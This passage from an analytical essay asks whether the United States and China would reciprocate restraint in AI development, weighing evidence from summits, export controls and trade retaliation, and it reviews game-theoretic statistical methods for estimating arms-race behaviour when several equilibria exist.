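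These versions aren't contradictory, but a general principle about AI is a different commitment from a rule about military operations. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that the governments also haven't explained how the military understanding would work. A state could break such an unwritten rule without being caught, so even a state that planned to break it would have little reason not to agree. Faisal (2026), in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*, quotes Bessent as saying that the understanding had nothing to do with competition. If that is right, both countries could fully honor it while racing to build better AI.

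Export controls are more informative than joint statements because they have real costs, including lost sales for American chipmakers. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, and BigGo Finance reports that it tightened the restrictions just before the Shenzhen meeting. The controls fit racing well, since they slow China without slowing American companies. But a government might also want a larger lead so that it has time to be careful later. An American offer to relax the controls in return for verified limits on development would be evidence for this explanation.

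China's reactions to trade measures are probably the best available evidence of whether it responds to American behavior. In December 2024, the day after Washington tightened its chip controls, Beijing banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In a truce late in 2025, China suspended new controls on rare earths, and the United States suspended a rule that would have extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese firms.

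In trade, China has both retaliated and answered concessions with its own, which makes it less plausible that it would ignore an American pause. However, each side can see a change in trade rules within days and reverse it almost as fast, whereas AI development is harder to observe and a government that concedes too much may not be able to catch up.

In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an "industrial scale" through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. The companies may have broken American developers' terms of use, but the two governments had no agreement to limit AI for them to violate. A country willing to match a pause would still have reason to catch up while its rival kept racing, so the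 accusations don't show whether China would match one.

Distillation would also make China's response to an American pause harder to interpret. If Chinese companies depend partly on copying new American models, they would slow down when those models stopped appearing, even if Beijing wanted to race. In the Bayesian example, this would raise the chance of seeing a slowdown from a rival that intends to race regardless, just as tighter export controls would.

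An analyst also can't treat each summit as independent evidence. The same two leaders met three times in seven months while trying to preserve the same trade truce, and that motive could explain most of the friendly statements.

### Learning from past disputes

One rivalry provides few tests, but researchers have data on many past crises. They have often analyzed such data with logit regressions, which relate the probability of an event such as war to characteristics of the states involved. A standard logit doesn't account for states anticipating each other's choices.

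Using a standard logit to estimate how a defender's willingness to fight affects the risk of war can be badly misleading, because the model can only fit a risk that rises throughout or falls throughout. Suppose a defender with a 20 percent chance of fighting back is attacked 90 percent of the time, one with a 50 percent chance is attacked 60 percent of the time, and one with a 90 percent chance is attacked 10 percent of the time. War then breaks out in 18, 30 and 9 percent of cases, so the risk rises and then falls as the defender becomes more willing to fight.

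In *Strategic Interaction and the Statistical Analysis of International Conflict*, Signorino (1999) proposed deriving the statistical model from the game itself. Signorino used simulated data to show that ordinary logit can produce misleading estimates. Signorino and Yilmaz (2003) describe some of the inferences from logit as "completely opposite" to the process that generated the data. When Signorino applied the new method to the game in Bueno de Mesquita and Lalman's *War and Reason*, the results gave the game modest support at best.

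A statistical model derived from a game must assign a probability to every outcome, which is a problem when the game has several equilibria. In 2003 Jeffrey Lewis and Kenneth Schultz published a crisis model in which states have private information about their payoffs, and claimed that the model always has a unique equilibrium. Jo (2011) showed that it can have several. In simulations with several equilibria, estimates of the payoffs sometimes failed to approach the true values, however many crises the data contained.

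The problem can arise even if the real game has only one equilibrium. To estimate payoffs, a computer tries many possible values and checks how well each explains the data, and some of those values may produce several equilibria. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2019), in *Estimating signaling games in international relations*, found that existing methods often failed for this reason, regardless of sample size. They developed three alternatives and applied them to economic sanctions. Unlike the standard methods, these showed that leaders' readiness to threaten sanctions has a U-shaped relationship with audience costs, the political damage a leader suffers at home for backing down from a threat.

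Researchers can sometimes estimate payoffs without knowing how players select an equilibrium. *Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) showed that this can be possible even when the model doesn't predict a unique outcome. One method uses cases where one player's choice is nearly certain. *Econometric Analysis of Games with Multiple Equilibria* (de Paula, 2012) gives an example from research on airlines. Southwest Airlines is unlikely to fly very long routes, so an analyst can infer other airlines' payoffs from their decisions on those routes without guessing what they expected Southwest to do. To apply this method to arms races, a researcher would need to find rivals that would certainly build a weapon, or certainly couldn't.

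Without such cases, the data may provide only a range. De Paula illustrates this with a game by Boyan Jovanovic, which can also describe restraint. Suppose each state loses some amount between 0 and 1 by restraining itself, with every amount equally likely, and gains *b*, which is less than 1, if its rival restrains itself too. Mutual racing is always an equilibrium. Mutual restraint is also an equilibrium if both states' losses are below *b*, which happens in a share *b*² of pairs.

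If 16 percent of pairs restrain, *b* must be at least 0.4. It could be exactly 0.4, with every pair that can sustain restraint doing so, or it could be 0.8, with only a quarter of those pairs restraining. In the second case, 48 percent of all pairs would be racing even though mutual restraint was also an equilibrium for them. Observing more pairs would give a more accurate figure for the share that restrain, but could not show which explanation is right. With a small sample, the lower limit on *b* is also uncertain. If 4 of 25 pairs restrained, that limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.25 to 0.59.

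Several methods get a more exact answer by assuming that all pairs with the same observable characteristics play the same equilibrium. De Paula considers this reasonable when the players come from similar places or cultures and share conventions. The assumption is much harder to defend for a sample that combines the Anglo-German naval race before 1914 with India and Pakistan's nuclear rivalry. Even if researchers correctly estimated how states selected equilibria in the past, a new treaty or summit could change what governments expect of each other, and the old pattern might no longer apply.

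AI offers very little data of this kind. The United States and China build nearly all of the most capable models, so researchers have one main pair to study. Observing that pair every year doesn't produce independent cases, because each government's choices depend on what happened the year before. Earlier arms races are imperfect substitutes. Governments directed the production of battleships and missiles and could usually count them, whereas private companies develop most advanced AI and can keep much of their progress secret. AI systems also now help to design better AI systems, which battleships couldn't do for battleships.

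The closest precedent between the same two governments may be a 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi promised not to hack for commercial gain by stealing trade secrets. The security company FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganizing the armed forces and fighting corruption at the time, which could also have reduced hacking. In 2018 a senior official at the US National Security Agency said that China was violating the agreement. It is still unclear whether China ever held back in return for American restraint.
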